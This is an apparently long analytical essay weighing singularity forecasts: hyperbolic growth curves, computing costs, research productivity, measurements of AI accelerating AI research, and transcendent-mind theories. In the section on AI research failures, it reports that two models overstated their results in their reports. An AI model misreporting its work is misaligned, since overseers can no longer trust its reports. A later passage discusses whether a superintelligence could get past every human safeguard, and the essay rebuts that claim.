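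The margin of 5.5 years measured how precisely the past data fixed the date if the same process continued. It did not include the chance that the process would change. The same is true of the margin on any end date calculated from a fitted curve, including those for milestones.

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that slower population growth also prevented a technological singularity, because population growth had been driving technological growth. Machines could do more physical work, but they could not replace the researchers that a faster-growing population would have supplied. He adds that AI might revive the trend by turning money into researchers. If so, falling birth rates stopped the feedback between population and technology, but a feedback between money and technology remains possible.

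### Does an end date mean a slowdown?

Korotayev's milestone curves become infinite in 2029 and 2027, almost the same as von Foerster's. Some big historians expect a leap forward around then. Akop Nazaretyan, for example, puts it around mid-century and thinks it will be more profound than the rise of farming or industry.

Korotayev expects nearly the opposite, that change will gradually slow down. Population stopped following a hyperbola decades before the final date and began to follow an S-curve. He thinks the milestones are doing the same, so he treats 2027 and 2029 as signs of a turning point after which the slowdown begins. He estimates that the turning point for both population and world economic output came around 1973. He also cites Sergey Grinchenko, who calculated that a mathematical singularity occurred in 1981 and interpreted the years since as a slowdown. David LePoire suggests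 possible causes, including more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of looking after the environment.

Korotayev is right that a formula that reaches infinity on a given date must fail by then, but this does not show what will happen instead. Growth could reverse, flatten or continue at a high but constant percentage rate. The population record is helpful because the reason population growth slowed is known, but the same reason would slow the pace of milestones only if that pace depends on the number of people.

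Korotayev argues that the rate of milestones is proportional to the population, so more inventors should produce more breakthroughs. But this leads to a different forecast from his own. In his equations, the population is 215 billion divided by the years left, and the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the same figure. Together these give one milestone for roughly every 108 billion person-years. With 8.3 billion people alive, a milestone should arrive about every 13 years.

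By this reasoning, if the population stabilized, the pace of milestones would stop accelerating and hold steady. It would fall only if the population shrank or inventions became harder to make, and it could rise again if machines took over much of the inventing. Korotayev therefore needs measurements of technology itself, as well as the demographic curve, to support his expectation of a slowdown.

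### Have three milestones arrived since 2019?

Suppose instead that the acceleration has continued. Korotayev's curve for Modis's list gives 2.054/(2029 − *t*) milestones per year. The number expected between two dates is the area under the curve, which is

2.054 × ln(years left at the start/years left at the end).

Ten years were left at the beginning of 2019, and 2.07 were left on 5 December 2026. The expected number is therefore 2.054 × ln(10/2.07), or 3.2.

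Counting forward from the last event on the list gives a similar answer. Modis dates the internet milestone to 1995, when 34 years were left. On the curve, the next milestone comes 34/2.054 years later, in 2011, and the following ones come in 2020, 2024 and August 2026.

A supporter of the argument could cite several recent developments as possible signs that the acceleration has continued. AlphaFold's success in predicting protein structures and the first mRNA vaccines both came in 2020. ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to the general public at the end of 2022. Since then, AI systems have begun to carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and testing software.

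But Modis groups events much more coarsely. One of his milestones combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. By that standard, AlphaFold, chatbots and AI agents belong to a single milestone. The vaccines are a weak candidate for another, since his list includes neither antibiotics nor vaccination. That makes one milestone since 2019, or perhaps two if someone makes a case for a separate development in biology.

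Anyone who splits up AI to count three milestones should also split up the older milestones, which would change the curve. The curve stays accurate only if people count recent events more generously than old ones, though this does not prove that progress has slowed.

A stricter test will soon be possible. The curve implies about seven more milestones between 5 December 2026 and 5 December 2028. Its supporters could write down now what would qualify as a milestone, so that they don't have to judge the importance of events in the year they happen.

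### Modis's own forecasts

Modis also gave dates for his side of the argument. He fitted his milestones with an exponential and with a bell-shaped curve, which describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. In both, the predicted gap after a milestone depends on its place in the sequence. The gaps keep shrinking under the exponential because it always rises, but they grow under the bell-shaped curve once it passes its peak. Here are the resulting dates beside those from Korotayev's hyperbola.

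| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Modis's S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2011 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2026 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2027 | 2515 |

Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone in 2012. In an update dated January 2020, he again found none, and suggested that the one due in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In his 2024 paper on entropy, which grew out of a talk he gave in September 2021, he kept the forecasts of 2033 and 2078 and took the absence of new milestones as support for his S-curve.

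In his 2025 paper, Modis added AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. His S-curve had predicted the next milestone ten years later than that, and the hyperbola had predicted it about twelve years earlier, so the two curves were about equally wrong on timing. The S-curve was closer on the number of milestones. Modis counts one, whereas the S-curve implied none by the end of 2026, the hyperbola implied four by then, and the exponential implied five by 2021.

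This is a modest success, and Modis judged his own forecast. He had already described AI as part of the milestone expected in 2033, so a defender might say that it came early. But the 2025 paper also changes the rest of the old timetable, using a new list of 14 milestones that starts with fire and moving the next one to about 2050.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses the same list to argue that complexity is close to its peak. He expects AI to add more complexity than the internet did. He also expects a cluster of advances around 2050, probably including bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, but thinks it will add less complexity than AI.

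The dates in his table do not show a peak. The last four gaps between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and no gap in the list is longer than the one before it. Since he calculates complexity as 1 divided by the gap, complexity has never fallen. The falling half of the curve comes entirely from his decision to fit a bell shape.

Modis chose that shape by analogy with cream mixing into coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream lies on top and when the two have mixed completely, but the swirls in between make it complicated. Disorder, or entropy, increases throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis defines complexity as the rate at which entropy increases, and concludes that human society should follow the same path.

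The analogy is a poor guide to this century. A cup of coffee is left to itself, whereas the Earth receives constant energy from the Sun, which living things and machines can use to build new structures. Modis accepts that his equation depends on the definitions he chose and doesn't hold in every case. Even if it held for society, it would imply only that complexity must peak at some time, not that the peak should come within a few decades of the internet.

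He also points out that population growth peaked about 25 years before his complexity curve does, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute new ideas. He does not claim that this proves a cause. The match is less impressive because the complexity curve has not yet turned downward in the data.

Forecasts about particular technologies are easier to check than forecasts about milestones. The 2012 chapter contains several and reports an earlier one about AIDS. The outcomes below are rounded.

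| Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population | More than 90% |
| Use in the European Union would not rise much above 67% | About 90% by 2022 |
| Use in the rest of the world would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | More than 60% by 2022 |
| Transistors per processor would grow less than eightfold | About fifteenfold by 2024, in one comparison |
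| American economic growth would slow progressively from 2013 | Between 2% and 3% in most years, with no steady decline |
| AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths by the mid-1990s | Correct, and the share then fell |

Modis's AIDS forecast is impressive. He made it with data up to 1988, when others were predicting catastrophe, and the figures for the next ten years followed his curve closely until better treatment brought deaths down. An epidemic is also the kind of process that S-curves describe best, because it runs short of people to infect.

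His forecast for the internet failed badly. He made it in 2005 and repeated it in 2012, saying that the rush was over. He expected a later wave in Africa, China and India, but only after about a decade of slow growth while those regions built the infrastructure. Instead, cheap mobile phones brought billions of people online without a pause. A new S-curve began before the old one flattened, much as Kurzweil would have expected.

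The result for transistors is more mixed. Modis noted that Gordon Moore, who first described the regular doubling, expected only three more generations of chips. Three doublings would multiply the count by eight, and Modis reasoned that a gradual slowdown would make the increase smaller. His data came from Intel, but Nvidia's graphics chips allow a rough comparison. Nvidia's largest chip of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors. Each of the two pieces of silicon in its 2024 Blackwell processor has about 104 billion, almost twice what an eightfold increase would give.

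However, the count would have grown 64-fold if it had kept doubling every two years. It actually doubled about every three years, so Modis was right that growth would slow but wrong about the ceiling. The slowdown matters less for AI than for desktop computers, because a company that needs more computing than one chip can provide can connect thousands of chips.

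## What trends in computing, research and AI show

Kurzweil's feedback loop depends on the price of computing, while Good's requires machines that do the research themselves. Records of prices, research budgets and world output go back decades or more, but measurements of AI systems doing AI research are only a few years old.

### How much computing a dollar buys

Kurzweil's longest series, updated in his 2024 book, starts with a machine that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in 1939. In 2023 money, a dollar spent on that machine bought 0.0000065 calculations per second. A dollar spent on a Google AI chip in 2023 bought about 130 billion. Computation per dollar therefore grew about 20 quadrillion-fold in 84 years, doubling every 19 months on average.

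The doubling time has changed little, from an average of between 19 and 20 months up to 2005 to 16 months since. Computing has therefore become cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate, rather than at the double exponential rate in his equations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a stricter method and finds slower progress. It reported in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips was improving by about 30% a year, or doubling every 32 months. At that rate, it would increase 14-fold in ten years, compared with 180-fold at Kurzweil's recent pace.

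The two figures differ mainly because Epoch compares chips that do arithmetic at the same precision, while Kurzweil takes the best machine of each period. His figure therefore includes a lot of speed that recent AI chips gain by working with shorter, less precise numbers. This gain is real, because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, but engineers can't repeat it many times, because a number can't be shorter than one bit.

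The total amount of computing has grown far faster than either price series. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, spending must grow about 2.5-fold a year to account for the rest. This fits the second loop in Kurzweil's law, in which success attracts money. But at that rate spending would rise nearly 10,000-fold in ten years, and no economy could pay for that unless it was also growing extraordinarily fast.

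### Does cheaper computing transform the economy?

The economist John Quiggin thinks the answer depends on how strongly demand responds to price. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applies an argument he first made in 2005 to the current AI boom.

Economists measure how buyers respond to a price change by elasticity, the percentage rise in the amount they buy when the price falls by 1%. If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people buy 41% more computing, and total spending falls to 71% of what it was. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and spending rises by 41%. After ten halvings, spending has fallen to 3% of its old level in the first case and grown 32-fold in the second. Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge because spending stays constant only if the elasticity is exactly 1.

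In the first case, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. In the second, more and more industries become digital and begin to improve as fast as computers do. The original post, signed John Q (2005), gives the example of communications, which improved by 4% or 5% a year for decades. Around 1990, the rate jumped to about 70% a year for anything that could be sent as digital data.

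Quiggin says that for decades the elasticity has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. He now considers two possible outcomes. Superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. In the second case, most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. In late November 2026 he found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but said nobody could tell for sure.

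His argument is about revenue and sets no limit on how capable a machine could become. But it matters for the feedback, because investors pay for new chips in the hope of future sales. If demand disappoints them, the 2.5-fold growth in spending will end, and so will much of the growth in computing.

### More research for every doubling

Accelerating returns should make each advance easier than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the amount of research behind it.

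The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, in line with Moore's law, while research effort, measured as spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers, rose 18-fold. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The paper estimates that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halved every 13 years.

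These figures also show how strong the feedback was. Transistor numbers doubled every two years, and the research needed to keep up that pace grew by about 14% over the same period. In the equation d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^*φ*, where *φ* = 1 produces exponential growth, this corresponds to a *φ* of about 0.8, so the growth rate would have declined if the number of researchers had stayed fixed. Researchers had ever better computers, but companies still had to keep adding people and money to sustain Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues report that later studies of software and AI algorithms also found this direct feedback too weak for progress to accelerate by itself.

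That weakens the third premise, at least in its simplest form. It weakens Good's argument less, because the same data show large gains from extra research. Effort grew by 6.8% a year and transistor numbers by 35%, so each 1% of additional effort came with about 5% more transistors. If better chips could supply the additional researchers, rising difficulty would not necessarily stop the process. Nobody could test this in 2014, because the researchers were human.

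The return on research into AI itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of performance, and they collect estimates that it improves threefold to tenfold a year. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year. If staff account for a third of research costs and grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, research effort triples every year. A 1% increase in effort then brings 1% more efficiency if efficiency also triples each year, or about 2.1% more if it rises tenfold.

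### Infinite output in 2047

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Growth in the model depends on the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model of population, but it is also subject to random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible futures. Output eventually becomes infinite in nearly all of them, with a median date of 2047.

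Roodman's date is close to Kurzweil's date of 2045, but neither is evidence for the other, because Kurzweil chose a threshold for computing and Roodman extended a curve. Roodman's curve is also not fully independent of the older population curves. Incomes stayed near subsistence for most of the last 12,000 years, so estimates of world output mostly follow estimates of population.

Recent growth also fits the model badly. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of the growth rate and the strength of the feedback, *a*. World output grew by about 3% a year in the 2010s. For output to reach infinity in 2047 from that rate in 2019, *a* would have to be about 1.2, which means that each doubling of output would make growth 2.3 times as fast. But growth slowed from roughly 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, even though output more than quadrupled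 between 1970 and 2019. Roodman acknowledges that the economy has lately grown more slowly than his model predicts.

He takes the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable rather than as a prediction of infinite output, so output might one day shoot up or plunge. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the model could produce an explosion followed by a collapse. He also thinks that if the long-run pattern resumes, AI is the most plausible route, because machines could supply the inventors that Kremer's feedback now lacks.

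### What a capabilities index can measure

Most benchmarks, or standard tests, can't show whether AI is improving faster for more than a few years, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model from the pattern of scores, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

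Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the average rate, so the record is above the trend but cannot establish a new trend.

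An index like this can show a change of pace. Epoch reported in December 2025 that the yearly rise had increased from about 8 points to about 15 in the spring of 2024, when labs began training models to reason at length before answering. But the size of a point is a convention, so the shape of the curve doesn't establish whether progress itself is linear, exponential or hyperbolic. The scores also don't show whether AI systems, extra chips or extra staff produced the gains.

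### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to separate those causes at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

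Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The measurements concern well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the basis for the 80% figure.

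A doubling of overall progress would imply a much bigger change in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons roughly as follows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about the estimate, she uses two to three times.
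2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments that run on scarce chips. If the two matter equally and the number of chips stays on its old path, tripling the output takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She puts today's figure at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's figure depends on the disputed doubling and on METR's guess about its cause.

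Even a tenfold speed-up would not prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which Cunningham and colleagues define as continuing with human staff and computing power held fixed. They object to Good's word "unquestionably" because returns to research may fall too fast to sustain the acceleration, even if machines do all the research. By their rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the Epoch index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9% per point. Over the 14 points that the index rises in a typical year, 15% compounds to a sevenfold gain and 9% to a little over threefold.

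So in September 2026 they concluded that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger. METR's finding is consistent with this, because AI can double the pace of progress while the company keeps adding chips and people, and progress could still slow if those additions stopped. For Good's argument, METR's finding shows that machines help improve their successors, and the September conclusion suggests that those improvements were not yet enough to sustain further progress on their own.

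Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop later. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each require 50 units of resources, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting that stage's requirement to a tenth reduces the total from 100 to 55, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total to 50.5. Further improvements can never quite halve the original total. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of this kind, because AI systems help most where a computer can easily check the result. They add that progress might accelerate in such "narrow" abilities without accelerating in the broader ones that the economy needs, which would resemble Quiggin's second outcome.

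*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two other requirements, capability and efficiency. In its account, greater capability raises the maximum amount of research that automation could ever deliver, while greater efficiency increases the number of automated researchers that the available chips can run. A highly capable model that is too expensive to run in large numbers would leave the loop with too few automated researchers.

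### Choosing experiments

Besides writing code, researchers must decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill they call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) attempts to measure the part of taste that concerns experiments.

The researchers wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions with the same AI assistant, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

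The main score is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, while the experts cost $9,123. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

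This is the most direct evidence so far for the ability that Good's argument requires, and it shows that ability accelerating. The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored the time taken and compared only the final results of the same runs, scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace.

The Epoch index has a similar problem, because a point on it evidently doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research skill. Before December 2025 the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. Research skill can therefore accelerate while the index rises steadily.

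The researchers also had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either, though this lack is often taken as a weakness of AI. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed existing recipes and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. The experts were better at judging significance. The strongest of them measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

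TasteVal's problems come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, and both models' multipliers fell by half or more. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The drop was similar for an older and a newer model, so it gives no reason to think that progress is slower on messier problems.

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into two existing forecasts. In a model from the AI Futures Project, it raised the chance that better taste alone would produce runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, it made the loop self-sustaining over most of the range of plausible values, provided that AI systems ran all the experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went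 to human researchers, the loop sustained itself only under much more favourable assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. Both assume that a trend less than a year old will continue and will carry over from one chip to a leading lab's enormous experiments.

### Where AI researchers still failed

Two other experiments in 2026 gave models less guidance, and the models did much worse.

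In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence about whether AI can invent such methods.

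*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports on what it calls shadow evaluations. AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the output and rejected both results. A companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that benchmarks have encouraged talk of imminent self-improvement because they test only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

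The two sides are measuring different parts of the job. TasteVal gives agents a well-chosen problem and a score, while Kirgis and colleagues gave them only a question and left them to work out what would count as a good answer. *rTaste* (2026) falls in between. Its agents read a new paper, propose small follow-up experiments and predict the results. Their predictions beat a simple base rate, and their favourite proposal matched the reviewers' top choice more often than a random pick would have. But a team of agents did not produce measurably better proposals than a single agent. *rTaste* also cites a METR assessment of four leading labs, which found no evidence that any of them let agents set research agendas or decide budgets.

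These failures are real limits on the models tested, but they may not last. Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and every model tested on them without already knowing the answer is older than the best models of December 2026. A result from July will soon be out of date if research ability doubles every few months, but the doubling time on TasteVal can't predict when models will gain a different missing skill, such as recognising a question worth asking. Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill of METR say the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data than most people realise, and they call for more experiments. Repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models would be a good start.

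### A few years of data and a law for billions

Prices, chip supplies and scores on the index are evidence of a trend, but they would look much the same whether people or machines had done the work behind them. The METR assessment and the experiments on research ability bear on Good's feedback, because they concern how much one generation of AI contributes to the next. They give the fifth premise real support, since they show improvement in the ability to solve problems, not only in the number of calculations.

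None of this confirms that evolution has been accelerating since the first cells. Evidence supports a theory to the extent that it is more likely under that theory than under rival theories. When companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips, hire thousands of researchers and discover a method that works better at larger scale, we should expect rapid AI progress whether or not the great transitions in the history of life came faster over time.

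Three trends count against the predictions that the general law does make about technology. The time it takes computing per dollar to double has held steady, chip research has become less productive, and world economic growth has slowed. If AI progress is now accelerating, it differs from those trends because machines have begun to do work that only people could do before.

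## From superintelligence to a transcendent mind

A superintelligence need not be transcendent. Writers who expect a transcendent mind use the word in four main senses:

- *Beyond biology:* the mind no longer depends on a living body or brain.
- *Beyond understanding:* people cannot follow its reasoning, and perhaps cannot control it.
- *Across the cosmos:* it spreads far from Earth and reorganises matter on a vast scale.
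- *An ultimate end:* it is godlike, or it is the goal toward which the universe has been moving.

A mind could be transcendent in one sense without being transcendent in the others. For example, fairly stupid robots that copied themselves could spread through the galaxy, and a brilliant machine might never leave its building.

"Transcendental" has another meaning in philosophy. Immanuel Kant used it for inquiry into what makes knowledge possible, such as the way the mind orders events in space and time. He used "transcendent" for what lies beyond all possible experience.

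### Beyond biology

Kurzweil mostly has the first sense in mind. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, forecasts that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Kurzweil still calls the result human, because he defines humanity as the species that seeks to extend its reach. By that definition, people's descendants would remain human however they changed, as long as they kept seeking to extend their reach.

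Hans Moravec expected machines, which he called humanity's "mind children", to take over from people. In *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), he estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large, he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. In the same book, he expected robots to match a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

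People can check this argument, though it assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina and that enough computing power will produce matching abilities. Moravec then imagined the machines leaving Earth and turning the matter they reached into computers, but he had no comparable measurements to support that part.

Going beyond biology is also a matter of degree. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) suggests that it probably began with farming, when people started to manipulate their surroundings.

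### Beyond understanding

The usual argument for a mind that people could not follow is Vinge's comparison with a dog, which could think for a thousand years without reaching a human insight. But people can write down a long argument and check it one step at a time, which dogs cannot do. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. It takes some work to discover which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. People could therefore check some of a superintelligence's results even if they could not produce them. They would have more trouble checking a fifty-year plan for an economy, because there is no quick way to test it. People may lose the ability to follow a machine in some subjects long before others, and may never lose it in all of them.

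Understanding a process is separate from being able to control it. Meteorologists understand hurricanes fairly well but cannot stop them, and farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

Telmo Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that a superintelligence can, by definition, find a way past any safeguard a human could design. This does not follow, because a mind that outdoes people at nearly everything still cannot do everything. Even the cleverest player cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Engineers may not be able to make a safeguard that secure, but finding out requires examining the safeguard itself.

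### Outward through the universe

The universe "wakes up" in the last of Kurzweil's six epochs. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) argues that intelligence will "trump cosmology" because it can redirect the forces of nature. He starts with asteroids, and expects people to deflect the next large one before it hits the Earth. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Kurzweil then says that computing can grow "in", by using ever finer pieces of matter, or "out", by using more matter.

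*Ray Kurzweil on the purpose of life* (2003), a blog post, quotes Kurzweil's prediction that "dumb matter" will become "sublimely intelligent". He supposes that one could call this "an end in itself". In an interview with Big Think, he describes the sixth epoch more simply, as the time when "we go out into the rest of the universe". Taken literally, this means that intelligent processes will come to fill matter throughout the universe. He argues for some expansion on the grounds that a civilisation that wants more computing will eventually need more material, but he asserts without argument that the result would amount to a universe that is awake. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so computers at opposite ends could not share a thought as the parts of a brain do.

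The sixth epoch would also end the acceleration that is supposed to lead to it. If intelligence spreads in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it has reached after *t* years is proportional to *t*³. To double the volume, *t* must increase by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. After 1,000 years the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Kurzweil suggests that wormholes, hypothetical shortcuts through space, might get around the light-speed limit, but nobody has observed one.

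### Inward to a black hole

The futurist John Smart also starts from accelerating change but expects civilisations to shrink rather than expand. His 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation takes on ever smaller and denser forms until it becomes something like a black hole. He argues that black holes may be ideal places for computing, gathering energy and merging with other civilisations.

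Smart thinks the universe is partly like an embryo. Much of what happens in an embryo is unpredictable, but a few processes reliably produce the same result, as identical twins show. He thinks the move inward is one of these reliable processes. Civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures", and very rare.

Computers have been getting smaller and more efficient, and Smart draws testable predictions from his hypothesis. He predicts that each civilisation's radio leakage should stop once the civilisation passes through its own technological singularity. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where he expects the older civilisations to have left already. But astronomers have not found any civilisation whose signals they could watch stop, and they would also see a silent sky if there were no other civilisations. An advanced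 civilisation might also be hard to recognise. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, mentions that one drawing energy from a spinning black hole could look like an X-ray binary, a kind of star system that astronomers have already catalogued.

The comparison with an embryo is the weakest part. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection acted on countless earlier embryos, but nobody has observed a second universe. Smart's argument also requires almost every civilisation to turn inward. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2007) calculates that self-copying probes using today's rockets could reach every star system in the galaxy within 100 million years. A single ancient civilisation that did not turn inward could therefore have left evidence of itself across the sky.

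Smart does not claim to know what would survive a civilisation's entry into a black hole. IEET, the website of an institute that studies emerging technologies, quotes him asking whether civilisations would enter as "informational 'seeds' or as conscious entities". He and Kurzweil draw opposite conclusions about where the same acceleration leads, so we cannot use the acceleration to decide which of them is right.

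### Two Omega Points

Teilhard de Chardin wrote his main account of the Omega Point, *The Phenomenon of Man*, around 1940. His religious superiors refused to let him publish it, and it appeared in 1955, after his death. He argued that matter gains a richer inner life as it becomes more complex, from single cells to animals with brains. In his account, humans then covered the Earth with a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. Because the planet is round and finite, people and their ideas press closer and closer together, and he expected them to converge on a single centre.

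Teilhard had evidence for the early steps, since animals with more complex nervous systems generally behave in more complex ways, and people have become more connected. But closer contact does not have to produce agreement, let alone one mind. He also held that Omega must already exist and preserve what people achieve after they die, because otherwise people would lose the will to go on. At most, this shows that people need to believe in Omega. As a Christian, he identified Omega with Christ, a claim that rests on faith.

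According to the philosopher Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Tipler revived this vision with modern cosmology and computer science, and with a clear theological agenda. Tipler presents his Omega Point as a consequence of known physics:

1. Quantum mechanics never destroys information.
2. A black hole that evaporated completely would destroy information. Black holes would do so if the universe expanded for ever, so the universe must eventually collapse.
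3. If parts of the collapsing universe were cut off from each other by event horizons, the information in it would fall to zero. This would break the second law of thermodynamics, so there can be no horizons, and the universe must end in a single point.
4. Such an orderly collapse would be infinitely improbable unless life guided it. Life must therefore survive to the end, and its knowledge must grow to infinity.

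The collapse would supply unlimited energy, and thoughts could speed up enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, as the doublings do in the hyperbolic formula.

Evolution plays a small part in Tipler's theory. He accepts the view of several leading biologists that intelligence is extremely unlikely to evolve, and quotes Francisco Ayala's estimate that the chance of it evolving on a planet with single-celled life is below one in 10^1,000,000. In Tipler's theory, intelligence evolves anyway because the end of the universe requires it.

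Physicists have challenged the second and third steps. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that many physicists, himself included, do not accept that an evaporating black hole would destroy information. Stephen Hawking, whose argument Tipler uses, had abandoned that conclusion in 2004. Tipler replies that physicists must still explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own needs new laws of physics. George Ellis and David Coule objected to the third step, arguing that the limit on how much information a region can hold shrinks to zero along with the universe, so knowledge could not become infinite. In *Genesis*, Tipler answers that this limit applies only when life's information is confined to part of the universe.

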